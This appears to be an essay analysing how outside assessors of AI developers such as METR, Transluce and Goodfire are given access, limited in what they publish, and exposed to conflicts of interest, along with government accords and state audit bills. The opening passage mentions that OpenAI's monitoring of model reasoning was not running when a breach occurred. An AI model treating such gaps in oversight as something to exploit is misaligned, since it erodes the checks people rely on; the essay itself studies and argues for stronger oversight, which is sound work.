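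Zvi Mowshowitz called the four organisations good choices and was glad that OpenAI had hired them voluntarily. His main criticism is that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The Hugging Face breach shows the need for such checks. OpenAI's systems for monitoring models' reasoning weren't running during the tests. A routine compliance check could have caught that before the attack, but a study of one training run probably wouldn't have.

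METR had proposed a wide survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. According to thezvi, METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents like the breach. Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its judgement with care, but the terms it criticises are in the assessors' own announcements.

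All three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in the autumn thought the company was walking back its promise. Tomek Korbak called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

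OpenAI replied in part that assessors have deep access where it matters. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that they could use "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Her statement and the critics' complaint can both be true, because a METR researcher may see more of one training run than most OpenAI employees do and still not know what happened in another.

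The company also called the agreements a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and how test results affect release decisions. If it happens on those terms, the first round will look like a sensible trial. But Altman's September promise included no trial period, and Anthropic gave METR broad access within five weeks of making its own promise.

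### Limits on seeing and limits on telling

Some of these restrictions limit what an assessor can see and others limit what she can tell the public, and they do different kinds of damage. Suppose a developer has ten serious safety problems. One assessor is allowed to publish everything she finds, but has only enough access to find three of the problems. Another finds nine but is allowed to publish only three. In both cases the public hears about three problems.

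The second assessor tells the company about nine problems, while the first reports only three. The second arrangement is far safer if the company wants to fix the problems, or if an independent committee receives the full report and can insist on fixes. But if management prefers to ignore the findings, the public can't press for action on the other six problems because it has no way to know about them. OpenAI's pilot was close to the second arrangement, since the researchers could read the code and the public got a summary.

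Limited access can also make a company look safer than it is. If a report lists three problems, readers may conclude that the company has only three, unless the assessor explains how little she examined. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with how such evaluations are run. This would help readers compare a clean report based on six weeks and a handful of models with one based on full access.

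An assessor can therefore be honest and free to publish, and still falsely reassure the public. Whether she wants to find problems depends on her ties to the company, not on either kind of restriction.

### Money, jobs and the next invitation

Under Anthropic's test of independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce refuses payment, which removes one financial tie, and free computing power is a smaller worry than a fee because an assessor can't use it for anything else. But Transluce also makes Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and AI developers are likely users, which could tempt Transluce to assess them leniently. American auditors faced a similar temptation when they sold consulting to the companies whose accounts they checked.

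Accenture earns money by helping businesses use Claude, so it would lose some of that income if a harsh assessment drove customers away. Anthropic could address this concern by publishing how much business the two companies do together.

Goodfire fits the role of independent assessor least well. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and part of Goodfire's task is to help fix faults in training. This may make models safer, but if Goodfire later assessed a model it had helped repair, it would be checking its own work, which auditors are not allowed to do. Thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money is better evidence of a wish to stay independent than a policy statement,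 though it is unclear whether the talks could resume.

People also move between the assessors and the companies. Balesni worked at Apollo before he joined OpenAI. METR began as a team at a research centre that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and Christiano now sits on the SSC. His history with METR could make him more willing to take its complaints seriously, but it might also make him slow to notice weaknesses in its work. Banning all such ties, however, would leave hardly anyone to do the assessments.

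OpenAI's protocols for the assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period can stop an assessor from going easy on a company that might soon hire her, or from taking the company's secrets to a competitor. Only the first effect makes her more independent. Reuters reported that developers worry about secrets reaching competitors. METR is an example of where this could happen, because it has staff inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

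The hope of being invited back may influence assessors more than money does. Transluce wants to do its second assessment in 2027, but the details aren't final. METR's study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on an agreement about scope. SecureBio may get more access and freedom to publish once Anthropic has seen its review. Each assessor has therefore begun work while the company still controls something the assessor wants.

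This matters even if nobody makes a threat. An assessor who finds something embarrassing can report it in full, or use milder words and expect an easier negotiation next time. She may even believe the milder version is better for safety, because it keeps her inside the company, where she can find the next problem.

Assessors also have a reason to be candid, because METR and Apollo would lose much of their value to everyone, including the developers, if people stopped believing them. A developer could also reduce the temptation to soften a report by agreeing to the second assessment, including its scope and access, before the first report is written. Transluce would have less to lose by being blunt if OpenAI had promised it the eight weeks in 2027 regardless of the December findings.

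### What governments ask for

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies still choose their own reviewers, and experts told Reuters that this puts the reviewers' independence in doubt.

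The signatories describe their promise in different ways. Anthropic wrote that companors had pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". OpenAI wrote that it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls and that the embedded assessments support this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator tests how a model behaves, whereas an auditor of controls checks whether the company follows its own rules. A company that hires only evaluators may satisfy Anthropic's wording without having its controls audited. Thezvi finds it plausible that OpenAI's agreements meet the accord, though they fall short of what Altman promised.

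The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search in good time and can't find a suitable evaluator. The code lists expertise, information security and a willingness to protect confidential information as qualifications. All three matter, but they don't exclude someone with personal ties to the chief executive. The developer also finds and appoints the evaluators itself.

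Two Californian bills from 2025 sought to regulate outside assessors as well as AI developers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and withdraw the designation from any that lost its independence from the industry. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Having a public official approve the assessors is an improvement on letting developers choose anyone they like. But developers could still have chosen among the approved organisations, and one with a reputation for leniency might have attracted the most customers.

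AB 1405 covered auditors of AI systems more generally, requiring them to enrol with a state agency and giving the public a way to report their misconduct. Registration lets a state find and exclude dishonest auditors after complaints, but certification alone didn't keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. This legal duty would remove one of the pressures on today's assessors, since a developer that disliked a report couldn't skip the next year's audit. It could still pick a more agreeable auditor if the law let it choose. To prevent that, a state could assign auditors itself, as Gujarat now does, or require a developer to keep the same auditor for several years and explain any dismissal to the regulator. The second method suits AI companies better because auditors need time to learn a developer's systems. Six days were not enough for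 three capable people to learn OpenAI's.
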